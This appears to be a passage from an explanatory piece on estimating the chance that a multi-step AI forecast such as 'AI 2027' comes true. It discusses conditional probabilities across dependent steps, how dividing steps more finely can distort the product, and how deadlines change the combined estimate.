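The second row assumes a 50% chance that AI methods are generally powerful. Each step is 95% likely to succeed if they are and 65% likely if they aren't, so each step still has an 80% chance overall. But anyone who has seen six steps succeed has good evidence that the methods are powerful, and should give the seventh about a 92% chance.

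Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct, even when the steps depend on each other, if each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. Seven such probabilities of 80% give 21%. The fallacy is to use probabilities that ignore the earlier successes, or to treat one route as the only one. The steps in *AI 2027* probably depend strongly on each other, because the same advances that make AI good at coding also help it do research.

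The result also depends on how finely the critic divides the steps. A critic who splits an 80% step into two equally likely parts should give each part about 89%, since 0.89 × 0.89 is about 0.8. Giving each part 80% lowers the combined estimate to 64%, even though the critic has learned nothing new. Critics can check for this error by estimating the chance of the whole outcome separately and looking for the reason if it differs greatly from the product.

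Many of these steps are more likely to be late than to fail for good, so the combined chance also depends on the deadline. If each of the seven steps had an 80% chance of happening by 2027 and a 95% chance by 2029, the combined chance would be 21% for 2027 and 70% for 2029. A missing step can therefore be a good reason to doubt a forecast's date without giving much reason to doubt that the outcome will eventually happen.
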